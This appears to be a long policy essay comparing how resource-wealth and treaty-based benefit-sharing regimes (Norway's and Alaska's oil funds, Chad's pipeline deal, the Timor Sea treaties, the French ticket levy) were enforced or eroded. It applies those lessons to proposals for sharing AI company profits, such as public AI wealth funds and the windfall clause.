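Norway found its first large oil field in 1969 and now taxes petroleum profits at a marginal rate of 78%. The state also owns parts of many fields. If a field earns $100 million in profit and the state owns 30% of it, the state receives $30 million as an owner and 78% of the other owners' $70 million in tax, about $85 million in total. Companies still invest because they can deduct their costs at the same high rate, and they cannot move the field to a country with lower taxes.

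Norway's parliament created the country's oil fund in 1990, and the government made the first deposit in 1996. The fund buys only foreign assets, because spending so much money at home would push up wages and the krone and hurt Norway's other exporters.

A 2001 rule limits spending from Norway's oil fund to its expected return after inflation. Governments first estimated that return at 4% a year and lowered the estimate to 3% in 2017. NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026) gives the fund's value on 30 September 2026 as 22,014 billion kroner. Three per cent of that is 660 billion kroner, or about $69 billion, roughly $12,300 for each of Norway's 5.6 million people. The money goes into the state budget and pays for things like hospitals and pensions, rather than being sent to Norwegians as cheques.

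Spending only a small percentage of the fund each year also keeps the budget steady. The fund lost 670 billion kroner in value in the third quarter of 2026, more than a full year's spending under the rule, but the loss reduces the annual allowance by only 20 billion.

The rule is a political guideline, and a simple majority in parliament could drop it. Governments may exceed it in a recession, as they did in 2020. It has lasted because the main parties support it, and the only permanent change to it has made it stricter.

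In mid-2026 the fund held 72.1% of its money in shares, according to *The investments*, a half-year report from its manager, Norges Bank Investment Management. In the first half of the year it earned 1,753 billion kroner, about twenty times the 89 billion it received from the state. Its holdings include almost 9,000 companies in 70 countries, according to AmCham Norway's *World’s largest sovereign wealth fund returns 5.8% amid AI optimism*. Norway has no frontier lab, but its people already profit from AI through ordinary shares in companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft, which a poor country could also buy if it had the money.

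Foreigners have no claim on Norway's oil fund. When gas prices jumped after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the Norwegian state's petroleum income rose from about 290 billion kroner in 2021 to about 1,300 billion in 2022. Poland's prime minister, Mateusz Morawiecki, called on Norway to share the extra profit with Ukraine. Norway did not accept that it owed a share. In 2023 its parliament approved 75 billion kroner for Ukraine over five years, and later raised the sum considerably. The aid was generous by most countries' standards, but Norway alone decided the amount.

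### Alaska: equal payments without a fixed formula

Alaska pays its residents directly. In 1976 voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's oil royalties into a Permanent Fund and to forbid spending the principal. The legislature can spend the fund's earnings. A state law called for paying residents about half of the fund's average income over five years. Alaska first planned to pay long-term residents more, but the US Supreme Court struck that plan down in 1982. Everyone who qualifies, including children, now gets the same amount.

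In 2016, when oil prices were low and Alaska had a large deficit, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the dividend. The state's supreme court upheld the veto in 2017, ruling that the dividend needs an appropriation each year like any other spending. Since 2018, a separate law has allowed the state to draw about 5% of the fund's average value each year, but it doesn't fix how much goes to residents.

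| Year | Payment per person | Of which energy relief |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1,884 | |
| 2015 | $2,072 | |
| 2016 | $1,022 | |
| 2017 | $1,100 | |
| 2018 | $1,600 | |
| 2019 | $1,606 | |
| 2020 | $992 | |
| 2021 | $1,114 | |
| 2022 | $3,284 | $662 |
| 2023 | $1,312 | |
| 2024 | $1,702 | $298 |
| 2025 | $1,000 | |
| 2026 | $1,200 | $200 |

Alaska's legislature set the 2026 Permanent Fund dividend at $1,000 in House Bill 263, according to *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026), a notice from the governor's office. The first dividend, in 1982, was also $1,000, which would be worth more than $3,000 today.

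*Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (Alaska News, 2026), an AI-drafted article on the fund's annual report, puts the fund at $91.9 billion. The $3.8 billion transfer made up about two-thirds of the revenue that legislators were free to allocate that year. The 2025 dividend went to about 600,000 people and used roughly $600 million, or a sixth of the transfer. An even split between residents and the budget would have given each person about $3,200.

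Keithley (2026), in *Why the Permanent Fund Dividend is an important part of Alaska's response*, argues that cutting the dividend to pay for government hurts middle- and lower-income families most. The arithmetic supports this, since a $2,000 loss is 10% of a $20,000 income but only 1% of a $200,000 income. Legislators can reply that the money pays for schools and roads in a state with no income tax, but having no income tax is also a choice, and such a tax would take more from the rich.

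Inflation can erode even the protected part of the fund. The constitution stops legislators from spending the principal but doesn't require them to top it up for inflation. The year to June 2026 was the second in a row in which they did not, according to Alaska News' *The Permanent Fund earned $8.2 billion* (2026). If prices rise by 3% a year, $100 of principal loses nearly $6 in buying power in two years.

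Alaska's oil dividend was popular, its size was set by a formula in law, and its recipients could vote, but the state still stopped following that formula. Recipients abroad would have to defend a similar payment without being able to vote in the country paying it.

### Chad–Cameroon: a promise that depended on the lender

Chad is landlocked, and exporting oil from its south required a pipeline of about 1,070 kilometres to the coast of Cameroon. A group of companies led by ExxonMobil would build it for around $4 billion. The companies wanted the World Bank involved because they hoped its presence would deter either government from seizing the project or changing the terms. The Bank and its private-sector arm lent nearly $200 million from their own funds, less than 5% of the cost.

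In return, the Bank expected Chad to spend the money on poor people. Chad's parliament passed a law on oil revenue that took effect in 1999, before the Bank approved its loans in 2000. The law required royalties and dividends to go into an account in London, and a committee that included members from outside the government to approve spending. Oil began to flow in 2003, and parliament rewrote the law at the end of 2005.

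| Use of royalties and dividends | 1999 law | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Priority sectors, such as health and schools | 72% | 65% |
| General budget | 13.5% | 30% |
| The oil-producing region | 4.5% | 5% |
| Savings for future generations | 10% | None |

Parliament also added security to the priority sectors, so the government could count some military spending as poverty reduction. Even the original law left out the companies' income tax, which became a major source of revenue once the companies had recovered their costs.

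In January 2006 the Bank suspended its lending to Chad and had the London account frozen. Chad was fighting rebels and needed the cash, and President Idriss Déby responded by threatening to stop the oil. In July Chad agreed to spend 70% of its budget on priority programmes, and the Bank resumed lending. Chad did not keep to the agreement. In September 2008 it repaid about $66 million in pipeline-related loans early, and the Bank withdrew. The repayment was less than a month's oil income for the government, which was then receiving more than $1 billion a year from oil.

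The World Bank's own evaluators concluded in 2009 that the programme had failed in its main aim of reducing poverty.

Chad needed the World Bank most in 1999, when its oil was worthless without a pipeline. By 2006 the companies had spent billions and couldn't take the pipeline away, and the oil price had roughly doubled since production began. Economists call this an obsolescing bargain, because the investor's bargaining power declines once the investment is made. The Bank could only threaten to withhold loans that Chad no longer needed. A Chadian law could not bind Chad either, because parliament could change it.

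Chad's government dropped its savings fund for future generations to spend more freely, including on its army, and health did not get a larger share. The government had some case for dropping the fund. Chad was one of the poorest countries in the world, and it had promised to save a tenth of its royalties while many of its children were dying of treatable diseases. Some of the original terms also came more from lenders than from Chadian voters.

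### The Timor Sea: a split that favoured the weaker side over time

Timor-Leste, a small and poor country north of Australia, became independent on 20 May 2002 and signed the Timor Sea Treaty with Australia the same day. The treaty gave Timor-Leste 90% of government revenue from a joint petroleum area and Australia 10%. Bayu-Undan, a gas field in that area, earned Timor-Leste more than $20 billion. Most of this went into a national fund with a 3% spending guideline like Norway's, though governments have regularly taken out more.

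Timor-Leste was entitled to 90% of the revenue from the joint area, but only one-fifth of the larger Greater Sunrise field lay inside it, which left Timor-Leste with about 18% of that field's revenue. Timor-Leste believed the field belonged to it under international law, but it could not take the question to an international court because Australia had withdrawn from compulsory rulings on sea boundaries two months before the country became independent.

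Governments then changed the split twice. The last column assumes, for illustration, that the field eventually produces $50 billion in government revenue.

| Agreement | Timor-Leste's share of Greater Sunrise | Share of $50 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 treaty, with a 2003 agreement on the field | 18% | $9 billion |
| 2006 treaty | 50% | $25 billion |
| 2018 treaty, if the gas goes to Australia | 80% | $40 billion |
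| 2018 treaty, if the gas goes to Timor-Leste | 70% | $35 billion |

In the 2006 treaty, Timor-Leste accepted half of the revenue and agreed not to pursue its boundary claim for 50 years. It later learned that Australian intelligence agents had bugged its cabinet offices during the negotiations, and in 2013 it started an arbitration to have the treaty declared invalid. In 2016 it began compulsory conciliation under the Law of the Sea Convention, a procedure no state had used before. A panel of experts hears both sides and proposes a settlement. The panel can't impose one, but Australia could not refuse to take part. Timor-Leste ended the 2006 treaty in 2017, and the two countries signed the 2018 treaty, which sets a permanent boundary.

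Neither Australia nor Timor-Leste could change these rules alone, whereas Chad's parliament could rewrite its own law. Timing also helped Timor-Leste, because companies had not started to develop Greater Sunrise and were unlikely to spend billions while the two countries disputed its ownership. Timor-Leste could therefore hold up the project by refusing to settle. Australia also had a reputation to protect, because in 2016 it was urging China to respect an international ruling on the South China Sea.

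Holding out was expensive for Timor-Leste. It has a larger share of Greater Sunrise, but the field has earned it nothing. Nobody has yet produced gas there, partly because the parties disagreed about where to send it, and the Bayu-Undan field stopped producing in 2025. The case is also a weaker precedent for benefit sharing than it first appears, because Timor-Leste was claiming gas that it believed it owned.

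### Public funds that would own AI shares

Several proposals since 2025 would apply the oil-fund model to AI companies. Hornstein wrote in *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds* that none had been carried out by October 2026, and expected some large American public pension plans to profit from AI shares first.

The most detailed proposal is the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in June 2026. Companies with more than $200 million a year in AI revenue would pay a one-time tax in new shares, large enough to give a public fund half of each company. The tax would apply to chipmakers and data-centre operators as well as model developers. A company that also has other businesses would first have to split off its AI business. A seven-member commission would vote the fund's shares, and Congress could spend 5%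 of the fund's value each year.

Sen. Bernie Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund would start at $7 trillion and pay more than $1,000 per person. Five per cent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,020 for each of 342 million Americans, so these payments would leave nothing for the health care, education and housing that the bill also mentions. Raising the $350 billion could also be difficult, because the bill's payouts must not require selling the shares, and fast-growing companies usually pay small dividends or none. If dividends came to 0.5% of the fund's value, they would cover about $100 per person.

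Sanders's office also claims that companies would bear the losses if share prices fell. That is at most half right, because a fund that owned half of the shares would bear half of the losses.

The money would go to "every man, woman and child in the United States". An Indian engineer living in Seattle might qualify, but one living in Bengaluru would not. Foreign shareholders would also pay part of the tax, because the new shares would dilute theirs. Suppose Norway's fund owns 10,000 of an American chipmaker's million shares, or 1%. If the company issued another million to the public fund, Norway's stake would fall to 0.5%, and Norwegian pension savings would be helping to finance payments to Americans.

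Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) judged Sanders's bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. The idea is still popular, and 69% of Americans surveyed supported moving half of AI companies' stock to a public fund (Stanciuc, 2026, *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*). President Trump has also spoken warmly of giving Americans a stake, telling reporters that it would be "a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). No legal mechanism for doing so existed in June (Stan, 2026, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*).

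OpenAI has proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would hold shares in AI developers and in firms that use AI. Its returns could go "directly to citizens", according to the proposal text quoted in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes the company's ideas as exploratory, and the proposal leaves open where the fund's first money would come from. *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) covers a more specific offer, a 5% stake in OpenAI for the US government. At the $850 billion valuation in Stan's article, that stake is worth $42.5 billion. This would be about $124 for each American if the government sold the stake, or $6 a year each if the stake paid out 5% of its value annually.

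Even a small stake could change how the government behaves. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, warns that a state that owns shares in AI companies would be reluctant to regulate them, and suggests that the companies may want this. Other countries would share the risks of weaker American rules without receiving the dividends.

Washington already holds stakes in companies such as Intel, but the income returns to the government with no defined use, so a separate law would have to direct the money to people (Schena (2026), in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*). Schena adds that Canada, Britain, South Korea and Saudi Arabia have begun to plan national AI-focused funds. In Britain, the MP Liam Byrne has called for a National AI Dividend Fund (Byrne (2026), in *A Piece of the Machine*).

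Two proposals from campaigners do include foreigners. *The Missing Institution*, written by Yelizarova for the Windfall Trust, proposes a global fund that would make regular payments to individuals, starting with the poorest communities. The fund could hold shares in AI companies, charge firms that replace many workers, or collect a slice of national taxes. Yelizarova prefers shares to profit pledges in one respect, because companies can shift or hide profits but a shareholder has a legal claim. However, public bodies would have to buy in early, before knowing which companies will earn the most. Equal Right's *How an AI Commons Fund can deliver UBI for All* suggests a levy of 10–15% on AI companies' revenue above $1 billion, plus other taxes and share stakes. It leaves open whether payments would be national or worldwide.

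Neither proposal explains why the United States would send the money abroad. If the $350 billion from Sanders's fund were split equally among all 8.3 billion people, each would get about $42 a year. That would add nearly 4% to the income of someone living on $3 a day, but each American would get about $980 less than if the fund paid only Americans. Yelizarova argues that a crisis might change politicians' minds, as the Second World War did before governments created the World Bank. That may be right, but it isn't a reason to share the money before a crisis.

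Equal Right's other example is more encouraging. In late 2025, the Marshall Islands began paying its resident citizens a basic income of about $200 every three months. The money comes from a trust fund that the United States largely financed, so American taxpayers are already paying for a dividend to foreigners. The United States owed compensation for testing nuclear weapons on the islands, and under the agreement behind the fund it keeps the right to bar other countries' militaries from Marshallese territory.

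## How the regimes compare on enforcement, free-riding and erosion

Most holders that have shared their gains, like the United States in the Marshall Islands, either wanted something in return or stood to lose something by refusing. The table lists what each holder stood to lose next to what its regime promised and delivered. National oil funds and the Chad pipeline agreement have separate rows because they worked so differently.

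| Regime | Trigger | Point of collection | Promised | Delivered | Cost of refusing | Main erosion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seabed mining | Sale of metal from the international seabed | Mining company pays the Seabed Authority | A share for every member state | Nothing yet | Little so far for a company using the American route | 1994 renegotiation |
| Pandemic influenza | Every year for cash, a pandemic for vaccine | Companies pay and supply WHO | About 11% of pandemic vaccine | $350 million in cash, no vaccine yet | Loss of WHO's virus samples | Gene sequences replace samples, and the United States makes its own deals |
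| Seeds and genetic data | Sale of a closed seed variety, or a company's yearly results | Users declare and pay | 0.77% of seed sales, or 0.1% of revenue | 2% of contributions to the seed fund, and $7,085 for the Cali Fund | Almost none | Little to erode |
| Kyoto Adaptation Fund | UN issues a carbon credit | UN registry keeps 2% of the credits | About $500 million by 2012, on one forecast | About $220 million by 2025 | No credits | Collapse of the credit price |
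| Montreal Protocol | New three-year budget | Fund bills rich members | The extra cost of switching chemicals | More than $4 billion | Lost trade for non-members | Budget below estimated need |
| Medicines Patent Pool | Patent owner signs a licence | None, since generic makers sell directly | Cheap versions of chosen drugs in listed countries | 62 billion doses | Reputation, and some risk of a compulsory licence | Companies license directly |
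| National oil funds | Oil profit or production | State takes tax and royalties | Saving in Norway, dividends in Alaska | $2.3 trillion saved, and $1,200 per Alaskan in 2026 | Legal penalties | Alaska dropped its formula |
| Chad–Cameroon pipeline | Oil sales | Account in London | 72% of royalties and dividends for priorities such as health | Little effect on poverty | Suspended World Bank loans | Chad's parliament rewrote the law |

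The Montreal Protocol's fund, the influenza payments and the Kyoto levy have together raised about $4.6 billion since 1990. Norway's spending rule allows the government to spend about fifteen times that amount in a single year.

### Five ways to make refusal costly

*Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club*, an economic study of climate agreements, identifies three tasks for enforcement: getting countries to join, keeping them in, and making them do what they promised. None of the five methods below did all three. They are ordered by how much they secured in the seven regimes.

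1. Automatic deduction. The Kyoto registry collected its 2% without fail, but the deduction reached only people who used the registry. It gave the United States no reason to join, and it does not touch the carbon trades that governments now make directly with one another.
2. Loss of trade. The Montreal Protocol's ban on buying CFCs from non-members gave many countries a reason to join. It has been much less use against a large member. When factories in China made CFC-11 illegally, no government cut off trade. Members of the seabed regime could refuse minerals mined under American licences, but so far they have only discussed the legal consequences.
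3. Contract terms. These hold for as long as the other side still needs something. Vaccine makers need new flu viruses every season, so they keep paying WHO. Chad stopped needing the World Bank once it had a pipeline.
4. Courts. Timor-Leste used a compulsory procedure under the Law of the Sea Convention to get a better share of a gas field. Alaskans who wanted their full dividend lost in the state's supreme court. On the seabed, two mining subsidiaries have taken the regulator to court, and the judges have not yet ruled on the merits.
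5. Reputation. Concern for its name may persuade a company to give away what costs it little. It raised almost nothing for the Cali Fund. It worked better against the CFC-11 producers, when scientists could show roughly where the gas was coming from and China's government had reason to act.

A government's power to tax its own companies would come first on any such list, but no international body has it.

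### What studies of treaties have found

The seven regimes are too few to show whether enforcement helps in general. In 2022 Steven Hoffman and colleagues published a systematic review of the effects of treaties in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They found 224 studies that quantified a treaty's effect and pooled the results of the 82 better ones, according to Hoffman's account in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*.

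*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect on average. Of the four kinds of clause compared within those five fields, only enforcement clauses, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, were associated with better results. Rules on complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. Treaties negotiated by more countries seemed to have less effect, possibly because negotiators weaken a text until everyone can accept it.

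This is the best general evidence available, but governments choose which treaties get enforcement clauses, and they may choose the ones they already intend to keep. The comparison also converts every result to a Z-statistic, which divides an estimated effect by its uncertainty. Trade studies often cover thousands of pairs of countries, so they can produce a high Z-statistic from a modest effect, which may explain part of the gap between trade and the other fields.

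However, the team planned its comparisons by policy field and strength of enforcement before seeing the results. They are listed in its published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*. In the protocol, enforcement included "naming and shaming". Poirier later described enforcement mechanisms more narrowly to the science magazine Nautilus, as a specific sanction from a court, committee or other legal authority. The finding therefore provides little evidence about informal pressure of the kind that worked on CFC-11.

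Poirier also told the magazine that trade and finance treaties worked whether or not they had an enforcement clause. A likely reason is reciprocity, which *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* uses to explain why countries follow trade rules. If Brazil raises a tariff it promised to keep low, the countries that lowered tariffs in return can raise theirs. A government that mistreats its own citizens takes nothing from other governments, so they have no equivalent concession to withdraw. Human rights treaties rely on reports and complaints instead.

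Most benefit sharing resembles human rights treaties in this respect. If a mining company pays no royalty, Zambia has nothing to withhold in return. The exceptions are cases where recipients had leverage: Indonesia could withhold virus samples, China and India could build CFC factories, and Timor-Leste could hold up the development of a gas field. The Pandemic Agreement would give all its poorer members a little of Indonesia's leverage. Its other commitments look weaker. *Adoption of pandemic treaty is historic*, a 2025 commentary, notes that governments have mostly monitored pandemic preparedness through self-reporting and voluntary reviews, and Hoffman's team found no benefit from oversight and transparency rules.

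### High compliance and easy promises

States keep most of their treaty promises, and few treaties punish those that don't. In the early 1990s a group of scholars concluded that enforcement matters less than most people think. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) replied with an analogy in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* A school board member compares concerts in her district, which cut rehearsals, with concerts in a district that kept them. She counts about the same number of mistakes and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money, overlooking that an orchestra that rehearses less will choose easier pieces. Similarly, states may comply with weakly enforced treaties because those treaties ask little of them.

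Governments also choose which treaties to make. If they avoid those they expect members to break, compliance will be high even where a more ambitious treaty would need enforcement. Downs and colleagues therefore look at a treaty's depth, meaning how much it changes what states would otherwise have done.

Their model shows why deeper treaties need more enforcement. Two countries start with tariffs of 100% and agree to cut them equally. A country can cheat by raising its tariff while the other's is still low, which pays off until the other retaliates. As the cut deepens, the reward for cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to protect a 5% cut, but even permanent retaliation can protect a cut of at most about 37%.

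Trade was their best real example. Under the old world trade rules, a country accused of a violation could block the ruling, and members authorised retaliation only once. When governments made deeper cuts in the 1990s, they also created the World Trade Organization, where retaliation goes ahead unless every member objects. This seems to conflict with Poirier's remark that trade treaties worked even without enforcement clauses. Both can be true if the threat of losing concessions was enough for shallow agreements but too weak for deep ones.

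Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On compliance*, set out the "managerial" view that this critique attacked three years later. They argue that states often break a treaty without having decided to. The text may be ambiguous, the government may lack the means to comply, or circumstances may have changed. They propose help, clearer rules and discussion as remedies, and say a treaty needs only an acceptable overall level of compliance. They accept that compliance and success are different. Members of the whaling convention obeyed its quotas in full, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

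Downs and colleagues answer with cases of deliberate cheating. The naval powers that agreed in the 1920s to limit their warships disputed some definitions, but ambiguity does not explain why Japan's cruiser *Atago* was 20% larger than announced.

Each view fits some of the sharing regimes. Russia fell behind on its payments to the Montreal Protocol's fund because its economy had collapsed, so a penalty would have achieved little. The companies that ignore the Cali Fund, by contrast, have the money and understand the payment formula. Elsewhere compliance is good because the commitments are small, as with flu vaccine makers' annual payments and HIV drug licences for poor countries. The vaccine makers' promise to hand over part of their output during a pandemic is a much larger commitment and has not been tested.

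The Montreal Protocol is the hardest case to classify. Downs and colleagues call it shallow, citing research that found governments had written down cuts their companies were already prepared to make. They also point out that most of the cuts came before the treaty was ratified. This fairly describes rich countries, but the treaty was deep for China and India, which were expanding production and had to stop. Members used both trade limits and money to bring them in. The Protocol therefore supports Downs and colleagues' theory better than their own account suggests. It also supports the managerial school, since the largest tool was financial help.

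### Who free-rides

Free-riding takes different forms depending on who does it, and a remedy for one form can be useless against another.

Some holders stay out of sharing regimes. The United States never ratified the Law of the Sea Convention or the Kyoto Protocol, and Pfizer and Moderna refused to share the know-how behind their mRNA vaccines. Better audits have no effect on a holder that has not joined. Members can only make staying out less attractive, as the Montreal Protocol did, or joining more attractive, as the seabed regime did in 1994, though the United States still did not join.

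Some users are inside a regime but do not declare what they owe, as with the seed pool. Larger penalties would help little there because someone must first detect the debt. The better remedy is a charge on something visible, like the one in the high seas treaty.

Donors underpay or stop paying, as most of the Adaptation Fund's contributors have since 2022. Billing them helps even when there is no penalty for not paying, as the Montreal Protocol's fund shows. The usual proposal for ending dependence on donors is an earmarked tax, which France tried for almost nineteen years.

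### The French ticket levy

On 1 July 2006 France began charging passengers who boarded flights at its airports a levy to pay for health programmes in poorer countries. Leading Group's *Information sheet on the airline-ticket levy* (2023) gives the original rates as €1 to €10 for European flights and €4 to €40 for long-haul flights. The civil aviation authority collected the money and sent it to a solidarity fund outside the general budget. Most of the money went to Unitaid, the agency that later founded the Medicines Patent Pool.

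The levy was easy to collect and hard to dodge. French officials audited airlines and penalised those that did not declare or pay, according to a minister's answer to Folliot in *Question écrite n° 71059*. The French Ministry of Ecological Transition's *Notice explicative pour l'établissement de la déclaration pour le « tarif de solidarité »* (2026) explains that, under the current rules, officials calculate the tax from the capacity of an airline's aircraft if it files no declaration. This fallback, which does not exist for seed companies, means an airline gains nothing by failing to declare.

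The levy raised €164.2 million in 2007, €172.9 million in 2008 and €162 million in 2009. Receipts fell only 6% in 2009, although it was a recession year in which air traffic dropped by 4.3% and some business travellers moved to economy class. A member of the Assemblée nationale, France's lower house, suspected fraud because receipts were €45 million below the aviation authority's forecast. An optimistic forecast is the likelier explanation, because the government lowered its 2007 estimate from €200 million to €160 million after seeing the first months' results, according to another answer in the Assemblée. Leading Group cites a government assessment and the French Court of Audit, which both found no loss of air traffic.

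The levy's receipts were far steadier than pledges to the Adaptation Fund, which fell by 86% between 2021 and 2026. They were also steadier than receipts from Kyoto's levy. A levy's receipts depend on demand for what it taxes, and passengers kept flying in 2009 for their own reasons, whereas demand for carbon credits depended on government targets.

Eight other countries had introduced ticket levies, including Chile, South Korea and Niger. Brazil contributed from its budget, basing the amount on what a levy would have raised, and Norway contributed part of a carbon tax. France still supplied most of the money. In *Evaluation of France's contribution to Unitaid (2006-2022)*, written for the French foreign ministry, Bertrand, Castella and colleagues (2023) put the French share at 56% and warned that such a dominant donor might discourage others from contributing.

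The table shows Unitaid's income in millions of dollars, from its *Audited financial statements* (2025). The figures include temporary contributions for COVID-19, and the rows may not add up exactly because of rounding.

| Year | France | United Kingdom | All others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 105.5 | 44.1 | 75.2 | 224.7 |
| 2021 | 105.1 | 0 | 88.5 | 193.6 |
| 2022 | 116.8 | 16.8 | 46.7 | 180.4 |
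| 2023 | 92.6 | 17.9 | 69.0 | 179.5 |
| 2024 | 92.6 | 17.6 | 45.9 | 156.1 |

Between 2020 and 2024, France's contribution to Unitaid fell by 12%, Britain's by 60% and everyone else's by 39%. The levy explains some of the difference, but French governments promised a set sum (€85 million a year for 2023 to 2025) rather than a fixed percentage of the levy, and they could have promised less.

They could also change where the levy went. Since 1 March 2025, the ticket levy's proceeds have gone to French transport infrastructure instead of international solidarity, up to a limit of €271 million for 2026, and anything above that goes into the general budget. In June 2025, the advocacy group Friends of the Global Fund Europe (2025) praised the levy and a French tax on financial transactions for providing money "free from short-term budgetary pressures". The levy has meanwhile risen, and French officials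 still call the lowest standard rate for a European flight, now €7.40, the "solidarity rate".

In October 2025, some deputies tried to reverse the change with *Amendement n° I-1539 (Rect)* (Gouffier Valente, Berville and colleagues, 2025). It would have sent €738 million a year from the levy to the French development agency, including €528 million to replace money that had come from the financial transaction tax, but the amendment fell. The French aid budget for 2026 was set to be 38% below that of 2024, according to allAfrica's *France Cuts Funding for Global Fund to Fight Aids, TB and Malaria*. Unitaid expected to raise $140 million in 2026 against a target of $300 million, and France and Britain were among the donors that had cut their contributions, according to Health Policy Watch's *Unitaid's Opaque Leadership Search Advances Amid Plunging Budgets, Calls for Reform*.

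Kyoto's levy and the French one therefore failed in different ways. No national parliament could redirect the Adaptation Fund's credits, but their price collapsed. The French levy raised money reliably, but an ordinary law sent that money abroad, and parliament could change that law in a budget.

### How commitments erode

Sharing commitments have weakened in seven ways, and people with very different powers made the decisions.

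| Form of erosion | Where it happened | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Renegotiation before any gain exists | Seabed mining, 1994 | Member states, under pressure from industrial countries that had stayed out |
| Collapse of the revenue base | Kyoto levy, from 2011 | European regulators, and governments that set weak climate targets |
| Exit by a powerful state | WHO, 2026 | The United States |
| Replacement by bilateral deals | Virus samples, carbon credits, lenacapavir | The United States, pairs of trading governments, Gilead |
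| Capture by a recipient's government | Chad's oil revenue, 2005 | Chad's parliament |
| Turn from cash to programmes | Seabed royalties, since 2022 | The Seabed Authority's Finance Committee |
| Diversion by the government that collects the money | Alaska's dividend, 2016, and the French levy, 2025 | Alaska's governor and legislature, the French parliament |

Renegotiation did the most visible damage to the seabed regime, but it also brought in most of the countries with mining technology. Renegotiation can also favour the weaker side, as it did for Timor-Leste.

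American vaccine makers' influenza commitments survive their government's departure from WHO because they are contracts, and a government's exit does less harm to a contract than to a treaty. The United States has also left the Paris Agreement, effective 27 January 2026 according to *How the Montreal Protocol Saved the World*. That exit removed a possible buyer of the credits on which the Adaptation Fund's new levy depends.

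Bilateral deals are harder to see as erosion because they change no existing rules. Each African government that promises its pathogens to the United States still belongs to WHO, but it gives up the ability to refuse access to them.

Shifting from cash to programmes is the mildest form of erosion, and it can be sensible, as the influenza money spent on laboratories and regulators suggests. But recipients may lose control over the spending, a danger Mpoto Bombaka and Tippet raise about the seabed.

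Seeds and genetic data do not appear in the table because their users have paid so little that there is not much to take away. The seed contract may still lose its value through the use of digital sequences, even if nobody amends it. Norway's fund shows no erosion. A fund with a finite job should shrink, so the Montreal Protocol's latest budget counts as erosion only because it is below what the treaty's own experts estimated.

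### Weak design, low value or shifting power

Seven hand-picked cases cannot give a success rate for benefit sharing. They are subject to Downs and colleagues' orchestra problem, because negotiators attempted only what they thought they could get. The cases are also not independent. The United States stayed out of the seabed and Kyoto regimes and has left the WHO, so three apparent failures may partly result from one country's foreign policy.

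We also cannot use these cases to separate causes that were present together. *Earth stewardship* credits the Montreal Protocol's success partly to the threat of trade restrictions, while *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* points to available substitutes and to influential states that would have acted alone. The Protocol had all of these, along with a fund. Even three yes-or-no features can combine in eight ways, and there are fewer than eight cases.

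The cases count against weak design as the main cause of erosion. The Kyoto levy had the best collection system of the seven regimes but still lost most of its income. Design does explain why the Cali Fund raised thousands of dollars and the influenza framework raised hundreds of millions, since only WHO, which runs the influenza framework, had something to withhold. But design depends partly on power. The levy on direct carbon trades is voluntary because the United States and the EU opposed a compulsory one.

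Low value explains much of the disappointment over the seabed, where there is still nothing to share, and would also explain why governments put so little effort into the rules. But it cannot explain why the agreement in Chad broke down after the oil price had roughly doubled, or why companies kept the mRNA vaccines to themselves when they were worth most. Holders have shared most readily when, as with HIV drugs, recipients gained far more than the holders lost.

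Shifts in bargaining power best explain when agreements changed. Chad rewrote its law once the pipeline was built. Timor-Leste improved its share after it found a procedure that Australia could not refuse. The seabed regime was weakened as its starting date approached and almost none of the mining countries had joined. Power explains less about the two levies. The Adaptation Fund's setback when carbon prices fell came from decisions about European climate policy, and Unitaid's in 2025 came from decisions about a French budget deficit. The recipients had no vote on either.

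## Which features could carry over to AI

No regime yet gives other countries a binding share of the gains from AI. The main proposals would take money from the shareholders of frontier labs, offer American technology in return for safety commitments, or ask donors to finance a fund. The only comparable promise the labs have made is OpenAI's cap on investors' profits, which lasted six years.

### The windfall clause

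The windfall clause is a contract that an AI company would sign before it became extremely profitable. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed it as a way to spread wealth from AI without waiting for governments. A longer report with the same title (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) defines profits as income before income tax and calls them a "windfall" when they reach roughly 1% of world output.

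The illustrative schedule works like income tax bands:

- nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output
- 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%
- 20% of profits between 1% and 10%
- 50% of anything above 10%

A company whose profit equals 2% of world output would owe 1% of the 0.9 percentage points in the second band (0.009% of world output) and 20% of the one percentage point in the third band (0.2%). The total is 0.209% of world output, or about a tenth of the profit. The table is based on world output of $120 trillion a year, close to the current figure.

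| Profit as a share of world output | Annual profit | Amount owed | Share of profit owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $120 billion | Nothing | 0% |
| 0.2% | $240 billion | $1.2 billion | 0.5% |
| 1% | $1.2 trillion | $10.8 billion | 0.9% |
| 2% | $2.4 trillion | $251 billion | 10.5% |
| 10% | $12 trillion | $2.2 trillion | 18.1% |

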